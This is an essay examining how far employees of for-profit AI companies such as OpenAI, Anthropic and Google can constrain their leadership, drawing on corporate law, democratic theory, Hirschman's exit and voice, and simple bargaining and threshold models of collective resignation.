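# Can employees constrain the leadership of for-profit AI companies?

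## Who decides in an AI company, and what employees can do about it

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are businesses with outside investors. Since 2018, some of the researchers and engineers who design, train and test these models have tried to change what their employers do. They have signed letters against military contracts, asked regulators to investigate, formed unions and resigned. In November 2023, nearly all the staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, threatened to leave together.

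An AI company's leaders are the chief executive, senior executives and board, who can legally commit the company. How far employees can constrain them depends partly on the law, which gives employees little power, and partly on how hard those employees are to replace.

### The chain of legal authority

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats this structure as the default from which some AI companies have departed. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive appoints the other executives, and together they direct everyone else.

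When an AI company agrees to supply a model to an army, an executive signs the contract within limits that the board sets. The board could forbid the contract, and shareholders who disliked it could elect different directors at the next annual meeting. The engineer who has to adapt the model for the army has no formal say. Employees do not vote for directors, executives do not need their consent, and almost everywhere in the United States an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that the law does not specifically prohibit. Germany and several other European countries require large companies to have employee representatives on the board, a system known as codetermination, but American law does not.

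AI companies pay their technical staff heavily in stock, and employees who own shares can vote them like any other shareholder. But the stock may carry no vote, or the founders may hold enough votes to win regardless, so stock gives staff a financial interest more reliably than influence over the board. *Amoral Drift* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in a company's future profits, and argues that these groups push AI companies towards profit even where the formal structure restrains shareholders.

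OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Those people include employees, but they cannot sue as employees if directors get the balance wrong. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can bring that lawsuit. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. A few long-serving engineers at a listed AI company could probably meet the $2 million test, but they would then have to persuade a court to overrule directors, who have wide discretion under the statute.

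### Control at Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has three classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B stock and together had a little over half of the vote, according to Alphabet's annual report for 2024. That lets them decide the election of every director, though neither has held an executive post since 2019. Google grants its employees Class C stock, so even large grants give them no votes.

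OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the business. Under a reorganisation completed in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so neither investors nor staff elect the members of either board. At the outset the two boards had almost the same members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that directors would put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions. Those terms may not be permanent. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes should its structure hinder a stock market listing.

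Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the newest arrangement. It joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 after selling $81.3 billion of stock, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust and a company belonging to the seven co-founders control the listed company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. The existing trustees appoint new ones. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. A single "Class F" share gives the founders 50.1 percent of that general vote, so they can fill those three seats alone.

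The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that the seven founders, with roughly equal and fairly modest stakes, would otherwise have had a limited say once public shareholders arrived. The Class F share gives them control that their stakes would not, and selling more stock cannot dilute it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. There are two exceptions to the founders' control. If most of them cannot agree, their share follows the split among ordinary shareholders, and it disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

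Amazon and Google each owned more than 13 percent of Anthropic after the offering, Zinner reported, but their shares, like those held by staff, carry no vote on general matters.

Anthropic's employees have a vote that staff at the other two companies lack, although accounts of it give little detail. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story relaying a report in The Information, described a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. When Anthropic filed its papers in October, Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, summarised this "Class E" stock as a vote on "specified protections". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees with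 them. On that reading, employees have real legal power over the company's constitution, because the founders need their agreement to override the trust, but they cannot override it alone. None of these accounts describes a staff vote on whether to release a model, accept a customer or dismiss an executive.

Popular AI pointed out that even Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing. They choose most of the directors, who supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to build and sell Claude.

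### Voice, exit and binding rights

Leaders who have legal control of an AI company still depend on staff who can do the technical work. In *Researchers United?*, published by Brookings in early 2025, a venture capitalist argued that technical staff hold more power in AI companies than chief executives do, because so few people can improve a leading model. He cited an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. He also cited pay packages of $5 million or more a year for the best researchers.

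The guess is loose and the number has grown since, as he acknowledged, but the mechanism is plausible. Leadership has more reason to listen to an employee when the company would lose more money, time and knowledge if that person left. A few researchers may therefore have a great deal of leverage, while a recruiter or a content moderator at the same company has hardly any. The essay also concedes that executives control the budgets for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that perhaps no single employee can stop a release.

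Staff can use whatever leverage they have in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *voice* and *exit* in 1970. Voice means trying to change a decision from inside, by objecting, petitioning, voting or bargaining. Exit means leaving, alone or with others. The two can strengthen or weaken each other. When someone quits, the remaining objectors may become more credible, or there may just be fewer of them.

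Both voice and exit can involve binding rights or non-binding votes. A *binding right* is a power that can be enforced against the company through a court, regulator or contract. A *non-binding vote* is any vote, poll or petition that leadership may lawfully ignore, however large the majority. An executive remains free to sign a contract that 95 percent of staff oppose in a poll, but a clause in an enforceable agreement can prevent the signing without any vote. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, hold shares that give them no general vote, but Zinner described contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. A union contract can give employees similarly enforceable rights, though usually about pay and conditions.

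A non-binding vote can still matter, because it tells leadership how many people are unhappy and hints at how many might go.

The means open to staff run roughly from cheap to costly:

- **Internal objection.** An employee argues against a plan in a meeting, a memo or a company reporting channel. It costs little and can work early, before leadership has committed itself in public.
- **Petition.** Many employees sign one demand. Signatures show numbers and, if the names are visible, which teams object.
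- **Poll.** Staff or management count opinion on a question. Unlike a petition, a poll can record the people who disagree with the objectors.
- **Refusal of work.** Employees decline a particular assignment and stay in their jobs. Leadership then has to reassign the work, discipline them or drop it.
- **Resignation.** An employee leaves, with or without a public explanation. The company bears the replacement cost, and the employee gives up pay, often unvested stock (shares promised but not yet theirs) and any further say from inside.
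- **Collective threat to quit.** Many employees state, publicly or privately, that they will leave unless leadership meets a demand. This is voice that borrows its force from exit, and it depends on leadership believing them.
- **Union bargaining.** Staff negotiate as a group through a union. Once an employer has recognised the union, by choice or because the law requires it, the talks can end in a contract that binds the company.

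The Brookings essay suggested going further by putting an employee representative on the board or setting up a works council, a standing body of elected staff whom executives must consult. Either would be a new part of the chain of authority, and leadership or legislators would have to create it.

### What counts as constraining leadership

Companies often respond to protest with much less than the protesters wanted. Saying that a campaign "worked" could mean that it won a meeting with the chief executive or that the company cancelled a contract. The scale below has six levels, each illustrated with a hypothetical case in which staff ask their company to drop a contract with a border agency.

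| Effect | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| No effect | The contract goes ahead unchanged and leadership does not respond. |
| A hearing or explanation | Executives hold a staff meeting and defend the contract. |
| Changed wording | Leadership publishes principles on government work, but the engineers' tasks stay the same. |
| Delay or changed terms | The company postpones delivery, or the contract now excludes a use such as facial recognition. |
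| A decision reversed | The company cancels the contract or declines to renew it. |
| A reversal that lasts | The company still refuses such work years later, after new customers, new executives or new money gave it reason to return. |

Here, leadership counts as constrained only from the fourth level upwards, where the company changes what it does. Changed wording is hard to classify because a published principle may become a standard that staff, journalists or courts later hold the company to, or may disappear in the next revision, and nobody can tell which when it is published. The last level takes time to establish. A cancelled contract counts only as a reversal until leadership has passed up a real opportunity to sign a similar one.

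### Attributing a decision to pressure

The scale records what happened after staff acted, not whether their action caused it. Causation is usually harder to judge, because it depends on a comparison with what leadership would have done if staff had kept quiet, which nobody observed.

Invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose that leadership would drop a certain kind of contract in six cases out of ten without any protest, and in eight out of ten with one. Every reversal that follows a protest looks like a victory. Yet six of those eight would have happened anyway, so the protest made the difference in only two of the eight, or a quarter. (This assumes that protest never hardens leadership's position, which it sometimes might.)

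Several things make a company likely to reverse a decision even without staff pressure. News that angers employees often angers customers, investors and legislators at the same time. Projects that attract protest may already be in trouble, with low revenue or divided executives, and divided executives leak. Leadership may even have decided to reverse course before it received a petition. Later explanations are weak evidence of why a company changed its mind, since organisers want credit and executives may prefer not to teach staff that protest works.

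Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, days after the board dismissed him, is the best-known example of how hard it is to isolate employees' influence. The Brookings essay credits the staff, who threatened to leave en masse. *Amoral Drift* credits both the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's powerful investor and supplier. Because both pushed for his return at the same time, the outcome alone cannot show how much each contributed.

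Some cases offer better evidence. Dated internal messages or sworn testimony can show what leadership intended before the protest and what it discussed during it. A concession that only the staff demanded is stronger evidence of their influence than one that customers also wanted. An otherwise similar rival that faced the same public criticism without a staff revolt offers a rough comparison.

Employees may also influence decisions without protesting. An executive who expects an uproar over a contract may never propose it, and that would leave almost no public record. A list of famous protests could therefore understate how much leaders take their staff into account, even if it overstates what protest achieves.

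## The argument that companies are not democracies

An executive who shelves a contract because employees might protest has let them shape a decision that the law leaves to the executive. Many company leaders think this is the wrong way to run a business, and economists and philosophers have given them several independent arguments. One is that executives answer to the owners, whose money is at stake. Another is that a large staff would decide slowly and badly. A third is that employees consented to take instructions when they accepted the job and can leave if they dislike them. Some leaders also say that elected governments should decide public matters such as war.

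### Whose money is at stake

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the owners' claim in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), published in the New York Times. He argued that an executive works for the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. When an executive spends the owners' money to cut pollution further than the law requires, Friedman argued, it is like taxing them for a public cause. Voters can remove a government that taxes them badly, but nobody elected the executive to raise money for public purposes or to choose among them.

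Friedman was criticizing executives with a social conscience, but his reasoning extends to staff. He wrote that people in a free market "can do good—but only at their own expense." If engineers persuade their company to give up a profitable contract, shareholders pay for the engineers' principles. Friedman made the same complaint about activist shareholders, who in his view wanted other shareholders to fund their causes.

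A related argument is about incentives. Shareholders receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, so they lose first when it does badly and have good reason to want it run well. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the Yale legal scholar Hansmann (2006) defined owners as the people who both control a company and have the right to its net earnings. He explained that people with control but no claim on the earnings would have little incentive to maximise them.

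In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that investors have the most to lose, because a wealthy investor can sell shares much more easily than a worker can change jobs. A sensible worker should therefore care about the company's long-term health at least as much as an investor does. Dahl also regarded company ownership as a legal convention that a democracy may revise. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, drew on the philosopher Christopher McMahon to argue more narrowly that owning a machine entitles someone to keep other people away from it, but not to order anyone to operate it. Authority over employees has to come from somewhere else, such as their agreement.

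Dahl's point about losses applies better to a recruiter than to a leading AI researcher, whom several rivals would like to hire. But the argument he was answering also fits AI companies badly, because Alphabet's founders and Anthropic's trustees bear a much smaller share of any loss than their share of the voting power.

Friedman also allowed for organisations with aims other than profit, writing that the manager of a charitable hospital should serve the hospital's purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a public mission written into their legal structure, so an employee who objects that a product goes against that mission may be asking executives to do what the company's founding documents require. Friedman's argument does not justify ignoring this objection, though it does not entitle the employee to a vote.

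### The cost of deciding together

Hansmann's main question was why employees so rarely own the companies they work for. Investors, employees, suppliers or customers could each own a company, and those who do not own it need contracts to protect them from it. He proposed that the most efficient owner is the group for which this total is lowest:

*total cost if group j owns the company = cost of ownership by j + the costs of contracting with every group i when j is the owner*

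Employee ownership would reduce some contracting costs. A company can underpay people who have spent years learning its systems, because those skills are worth less elsewhere. That risk would be smaller if they owned the company. Hansmann also thought employees should be good at judging their managers, but he concluded that the cost of making decisions together usually outweighs these advantages.

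Voting takes time, because people have to learn about an issue, argue over it and build coalitions. It can also lead to poor decisions. A majority may vote for something that benefits each of its members slightly and harms a minority badly, or the people who control the agenda may get their way. Both problems grow as the voters' interests diverge.

Hansmann's evidence is the pattern of ownership across industries. Farmers' marketing cooperatives usually handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risk, and he inferred that they do this to keep their members' interests alike. Employee-owned companies tend to belong to one kind of worker, such as the drivers of a bus company. Law firms, the best-known exception to investor ownership, have partners who do similar work, have little hierarchy among themselves and need little outside capital. Some leading firms divided profits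 strictly by age, apparently to avoid quarrels over who deserved more. Hansmann's *Employee Ownership Of Firms* (1998) concluded that employee ownership often works well where the controlling employees have very similar interests, but that they commonly do not.

Employee democracy would fail at a large AI company. Safety researchers, sales staff and chip engineers want different things, as do long-serving employees with valuable stock and recent recruits with little. If the whole staff had to approve every model release, the company might lose its lead over rivals during the debate. It would also still need billions of dollars from investors, who might not provide the money on those terms.

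Economists disagree about how much the rarity of worker control proves. Skillman and Dow (2005) report in *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms* that worker-run companies account for less than 1 percent of employment in most countries of North America and western Europe. They argue that workers disagree more than investors because money moves between companies much more easily than people do. An investor can hold small stakes in hundreds of companies and wants each to be worth as much as possible. A worker usually has one employer, and so cares about its products, its working conditions and how risky its plans are.

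In their mathematical model, this difference leaves worker-run companies vulnerable to takeover by investors, even when they are run efficiently, while investor-run companies are much harder for workers to take over. Worker control could therefore be rare even if it is not inefficient. Dahl's *A Right to Workplace Democracy?* (2001) likewise argued that employee-owned companies could be as efficient as existing American corporations.

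Hansmann's argument is strong against giving staff control of a whole AI company. It is weaker against giving them a limited say, because a poll on one contract takes little time and leaves all other decisions to management. German employees, for example, elect some company directors but do not vote on each product.

### Politics at work: Coinbase and Google

A more practical worry about collective decisions is that political argument distracts people from their jobs, and two technology executives have acted on it. In September 2020, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced that the company would not take up social causes unrelated to its mission and that staff should not debate them at work. He had recently clashed with employees over whether Coinbase should publicly support Black Lives Matter. He offered anyone who disagreed with the policy severance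 of four months' pay, or six months' pay if they had been there more than three years.

Armstrong reported that about 60 people, or 5 percent of the staff, had accepted the offer by early October. It was generous by American standards and made leaving a realistic option. But the count includes only people willing to give up their jobs over the policy, which takes much more than disagreeing with it. Those who left also lost any unvested stock in a company that went public the following April.

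Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, made a similar argument in a memo to staff in April 2024, the day after Google dismissed employees over sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Most of the memo described a reorganisation of the company's AI teams. Towards the end, Pichai praised Google's tradition of open discussion but told employees that "this is a business" and that they should not use the company as a personal platform or fight over disruptive issues at work.

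Both policies depend on separating politics from work. That is easy when staff at a cryptocurrency exchange want a statement about policing. But when engineers at an AI company object to supplying an army, the political question is about their own product, and managers have to discuss it to do business. Armstrong's rule allowed debate on matters connected with the company's mission. At an AI company, that exception could cover most of the subjects employees have protested about.

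### Consent and the freedom to leave

Dahl's broadest claim was that if democracy is right for the state, it is right for companies too. In Dissent's *Democracy in the Workplace*, he added that anyone who rejects it for companies implies that it is unjustified in the state as well. The claim rests on seven conditions, which Mayer set out from *A Preface to Economic Democracy*:

- The group's decisions bind its members.
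- Members deliberate before the group adopts rules.
- Only people subject to the decisions should make them.
- Each person's good deserves equal consideration.
- Each adult is the final judge of his or her own interests.
- Members are about equally qualified to judge which matters need a collective decision.
- People with equally good claims to something divisible, such as votes, should get equal shares.

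Where all seven hold, Dahl argued, every member has a right to an equal vote.

Dahl expected two objections. The first was that a company's orders do not really bind anyone, because it cannot imprison people who disobey. He answered that losing one's livelihood is a severe enough penalty. The second was that employees are not competent to govern a company. He replied that most people know more about their employer than about public affairs, so this objection would count even more heavily against letting them vote in elections.

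Mayer rejected Dahl's conclusion, but not because employees can leave. The philosopher Richard Arneson had already argued that people who could go elsewhere have less claim to a vote. Mayer thought this argument would also weaken people's claim to vote in their own town. Most Americans could move away fairly easily, but he thought they should still have a vote in how their town is run.

Mayer thought the important difference between states and companies was how people come under their authority. A state claims power over everyone in its territory without asking them, but a company has to recruit people, who can avoid its rules by turning down the job. Mayer compared employees to novices entering a monastery, who know that they will not choose their superiors. Few people think this is unjust, even though leaving a monastery may be harder than leaving a job.

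Dahl objected that most workers have neither capital nor scarce skills, and so cannot bargain over the terms of their employment. In *A Rejoinder to Robert Dahl* (2001), Mayer replied that he had already granted this and more. In his original paper, he accepted that need can leave a worker with little real choice, and proposed giving workers better choices through a generous welfare state or a wider distribution of property. He also suggested that the law might guarantee workers a minimum of voice, perhaps by requiring unions or codetermination. Mayer therefore denies that employees have a moral right to an equal vote, but his position allows for laws that give them considerable power.

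The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more sceptical of consent. In her lecture *When the Market Was “Left”*, she traced the idea that free markets make workers independent to a time when many expected to become self-employed. Large factories ended that prospect for most people, but the idea survived. In a second lecture, which became part of her book *Private Government* (2017), she argued that most American workplaces are a kind of government, because managers can give orders and punish disobedience without having to explain their reasons to workers.

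Anderson did not think that a right to leave makes such power legitimate. She observed that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also compared workers who can choose freely among employers that are much the same to hypothetical citizens of communist eastern Europe who could move to any country behind the Iron Curtain. Competition for residents might have made those regimes less harsh, but it would not have justified them.

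For AI researchers, the difficulty of leaving and the similarity of rival companies point to different conclusions. Leaving is easier for them than for most workers because their skills are scarce and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Anderson excluded from her complaint the small elite who can dictate their own terms. But some researchers would still lose a great deal of unvested stock, and those on skilled-worker visas generally have 60 days to find another sponsor.

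Moving to a rival would resolve only some employees' objections. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A researcher who left one of these companies because they opposed all military work would have found the other three doing it too. Someone who objected only to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons had a better alternative in early 2026, when Anthropic was demanding guarantees against both uses (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

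Companies can also change after people join. OpenAI's usage rules banned military applications until January 2024, so earlier recruits had accepted jobs at a company with a different policy. Mayer could fairly answer that they had also accepted management's power to change it. But accepting such a broad power is little evidence of consent to any particular decision. Employees have a weaker complaint about having no vote if they can leave, but the complaint regains much of its strength when leaving would be ruinous or every alternative is the same.

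Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the comparison between companies and states in 2016. They rejected six objections to it: that the two have different purposes, that shareholders have property rights, that workers consent, that workers can leave, that workers lack expertise, and that companies are more fragile than states. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, called their study the most complete on the subject but thought it paid too little attention to the nature of authority. States can use physical force, for example, and control more of a person's life than an employer does. Companies must also obey the state.

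González-Ricoy concluded that managers should nevertheless be accountable to employees and respect their civil liberties, unless there are strong reasons against it. Efficiency could be such a reason, though he did not think it should automatically take priority. The fragility objection seems to me the hardest to dismiss in AI. A state can survive several years of indecision, but an AI company that falls a year behind may lose its customers and best staff.

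### Military work and elected governments

An employee's consent cannot settle what a company may do to other people. Most protests at AI companies have concerned outsiders who never signed an employment contract, such as people an army might watch or attack. On decisions that affect these outsiders, leaders appeal to elected government.

Sam Altman made that appeal to OpenAI's staff in early 2026. On Friday 27 February he told a company meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, and OpenAI struck the deal within hours, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). The government had just blacklisted Anthropic after the company demanded guarantees. Altman defended the agreement in a public question session over the weekend and met staff again on Tuesday 3 March.

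At a meeting with staff, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees that they did not "get to make operational decisions". He said they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." This account comes from a person familiar with the meeting and appears in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026). According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, Altman also said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas.

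A serious democratic argument lies behind these remarks. Voters can remove a president and legislators can cut off money for a war, but nobody outside OpenAI can vote out its engineers, whose opinions may differ greatly from those of the country. Friedman accused people who pursue public aims through companies of using undemocratic means to get what they had failed to win democratically. In a similar example from Mayer, police officers have no right to elect their chief, because policing belongs to all citizens, and officers share in controlling it only as citizens.

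But the appeal to elected government limits executives as much as engineers. Altman has no more of a mandate to choose military targets than his staff do. The appeal also doesn't oblige a company to sell. A supplier that turns down an army has not overruled the government, which can buy from someone else or ask legislators to compel the sale. If OpenAI's leaders may decide whether to accept a military contract, the appeal cannot explain why their employees should have no part in that decision. To justify excluding them, leaders would have to argue from ownership, efficiency or consent instead.

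Altman's position was that a supplier may set conditions on its technology but should not judge individual operations. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that he told staff he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that officials would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safety stack is OpenAI's set of safeguards on its models. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also renegotiating its contract that week.

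That is a reasonable division of labour, since engineers know where a model is likely to fail and elected officials answer for the war. The division is less clear when someone must decide whether a model is reliable enough to help choose targets, which is both a technical and a military judgment. Voters also cannot easily supervise uses that the government keeps secret. Friedman rejected on principle the complaint that politics is too slow for urgent problems, but he did not discuss what should happen when voters cannot find out what they are supposed to judge.

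### Authority and influence

"This is not a democracy" can mean that employees *should not* decide what a company does, or that they *cannot* affect what it does. Even if all the arguments for leadership's authority succeed, they establish only the first claim.

Friedman himself accepted in his essay that a company might spend money on its local community because this made it easier to attract good employees. Suppose a contract would bring in $10 million of profit but drive away researchers who would cost $50 million to replace. An executive who turned it down would be serving the shareholders, whatever he or she thought of the researchers' reasons. Friedman also did not object to people refusing to work for particular companies, since they bear the cost themselves.

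A researcher may be able to stop a project because few other people could do the work, but being hard to replace does not make the researcher wise or confer a public mandate. The researcher could use the same leverage to delay a dangerous release or to protect a lucrative one.

Anderson makes the same distinction, though she has little sympathy for managers' authority. She wrote that the possibility that people will leave may give rulers a reason to restrain themselves, but it does not take away their power.

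## The argument that leaving is a form of voice

Employees who cannot outvote their leaders may still be able to worry them by leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman, who coined the terms "exit" and "voice", explained how this works and why it can fail. The book examines what makes a company, party or state recover when its performance declines.

When customers leave a company, its managers see revenue fall and know that something is wrong, though not necessarily what. They learn more from a complaint, but it takes effort to make and they can ignore it. Hirschman argued that managers pay more attention to a complaint when they know the person making it could leave, even if nobody mentions the possibility. Complaints are therefore more effective when leaving is easy, but they are also rarer, because many people will leave instead.

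Hirschman had seen this turn out badly in Nigeria, where lorries competed with the state railway for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, which left the railway's managers with fewer critics. The managers could rely on public money, so the competition did not push them to improve. Hirschman expected the same in state schools when the parents most concerned about quality move their children to private ones.

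Some people can leave an organisation but not escape the effects of what it does. An official who resigns over a war is still a citizen of the country fighting it, and an AI researcher who expects a catastrophe is no safer after resigning. Such people have a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst, and the reason grows stronger as things deteriorate. Hirschman thought this had trapped officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened to them and continued the war. By staying whatever happened, the dissenters had given up the threat to resign in protest, which was their strongest means of influence.

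### Quitting as a source of power

The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied Hirschman's ideas to the workplace in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). They thought employers learn little from resignations, partly because people who are leaving have no reason to be frank. What employers do learn is mostly about the workers who can move most easily, who tend to be young. Someone with a family, a mortgage and 20 years in the job may be just as unhappy, but the employer has less reason to care. They argued that a union represents the typical worker better and protects individuals who would be afraid to complain alone.

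Freeman and Medoff found that union members quit much less often than similar workers on the same pay. Yet union members reported being no happier in their jobs, and often less happy. Freeman and Medoff took this as evidence that unions replace exit with voice, since members air grievances that would lead other workers to leave. Pensions and seniority may also explain part of the difference, because union jobs often come with both and workers don't want to give them up.

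In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the political theorist Mark Warren argued that people who can leave don't have to win a majority or argue in public to have influence, because leaders who know that people can leave may adjust their plans in advance. He thought democracies should therefore spread the ability to leave as deliberately as they spread votes, especially among people who have little voice. His argument depends on people having somewhere better to go, which AI researchers lack when every rival does the work they object to.

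### When it pays to concede

A simple bargaining model gives a rough idea of how many departures it would take to change a decision. Leaders who care only about cost should concede when

*number threatening to leave × share who would really go × replacement cost per person > cost of conceding*

Suppose, for illustration, that dropping a contract would cost an AI company $400 million, and that each departure would cost it $5 million in recruitment, delay and lost knowledge. If 50 employees threaten to leave unless it drops the contract, and leaders believe all of them, refusing would cost $250 million, so leaders should keep the contract. If 100 employees make the same threat, refusing would cost $500 million, so leaders should give way. The two costs are equal at 80 departures.

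| Employees threatening to leave | Share leaders expect to go | Expected loss from refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | $250 million | Refuse |
| 100 | 100% | $500 million | Concede |
| 100 | 70% | $350 million | Refuse |
| 100 | 90% | $450 million | Concede |
| 200 | 50% | $500 million | Concede |

Whether leaders believe a threat to leave depends largely on what other employers are offering. Suppose that staying is worth $4 million to each of the 100 employees over the next two years, mostly in unvested stock. If a rival offers $3 million, leaving costs each of them $1 million, and perhaps 90 would leave. If the best offer is $1 million, leaving costs $3 million, and perhaps only 40 would. The company's expected loss falls from $450 million to $200 million, even though the employees' views of the contract haven't changed. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in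 2023, they could cite an offer of jobs at Microsoft.

Leaders can also pay people to stay. A bonus of $1 million for each of the 100 who remained would cost less than dropping the contract as long as fewer than 75 left anyway. Google seems to have done something like this with DeepMind, which it bought in 2014. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, cites a New York Times report that DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017 because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

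The model includes only departures that a concession would prevent. If 30 of the 100 employees were about to join a rival for more money anyway, conceding would prevent only 70 departures, worth $350 million, and would no longer be worth its cost. Leaders may also see conceding as more costly if they expect it to encourage further demands.

But $5 million per person may be far too low when a whole team leaves together, because nobody remains to train the replacements. Losing fifty people from the group that trains the company's main model could do more damage than losing 100 from across the company, and those fifty might also found a competitor. The Brookings essay called the risk of losing staff "potentially fatal" for AI laboratories. If losing a team could destroy the company, leaders would have good reason to concede even to a threat they thought unlikely to be carried out.

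### The difficulty of going second

In this example, an employee who quits alone over the contract gives up pay and stock and costs the company $5 million, but the company would change course only after losing 80 people. Most employees will therefore want to know how many others will quit with them.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they join. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to resignations.

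If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 for how many colleagues must quit before they do, the person with a threshold of 0 quits first, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have left. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first person would still quit, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two departures.

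The two groups have almost identical opinions, yet an outsider would probably conclude that the first company was in revolt and the second had one eccentric employee. The number of people who resign can therefore be a very poor guide to how many would be willing to leave in the right circumstances.

Conditional pledges are one way around the problem. Each employee privately promises a trusted person that they will resign if a stated number of colleagues do too. That person keeps the promises secret and looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. In the second company, that group is all 100 employees, because even the most cautious employee would resign if the 99 others did. Since they all resign together, nobody has to be the second to leave.

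In practice it would be easier to set one minimum for everybody. In the bargaining example, the minimum should be at least 81, because if fewer people left, leaders would lose less by refusing than by conceding. The organisers would also want more signatures than the minimum. If exactly 81 people sign, leaders need to persuade only one to withdraw to release the rest from the pledge, but if 100 sign, the pledge survives 19 withdrawals. The pledge is still only a promise, because a court is unlikely to make people resign after they change their minds. Employees may also exaggerate their willingness to leave if they expect the threat alone to succeed, and leaders will suspect this.

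### Leverage that may not last

Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI workers should use their power soon. Some researchers can now command pay packages worth a billion dollars, but they are trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, companies could replace their most expensive staff with computer chips. Some people in the industry were predicting this by the end of 2026, but Lovely expected it to take longer. A researcher who had recently left a leading company gave CNN a similar forecast about bargaining power, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

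In terms of the bargaining model, Lovely argues that the cost of replacing employees is high now and will collapse. A threat by 100 people to leave, worth $500 million today, would be worth $50 million if each departure cost the company only $500,000. It is uncertain whether automation will have that effect, and a peak in replacement cost is hard to recognise until it has passed.

Lovely also thought that open letters and protests had stopped working, since Google and OpenAI both made deals with the Pentagon in 2026 despite letters from their staff. He wanted workers to make giving in to the government worse for executives than resisting it. Employees at Google DeepMind in Britain were considering one way to do this, "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve Google's Gemini models much but make enough minor updates to escape detection. Such a strike would do the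 company some of the harm that resignations would, without anyone losing a job. But leaders cannot respond to a strike they have not noticed, so the organisers would have to announce it, or at least threaten it, to win anything.

Lovely did not expect AI workers, even at the height of their power, to turn their employers away from automating research. The model suggests that too many of them would have to leave. If giving up that goal would cost a company $100 billion, it would take 20,000 departures, each costing the company $5 million, to match that loss. Workers could far more easily influence a decision about a military contract worth a few hundred million dollars.

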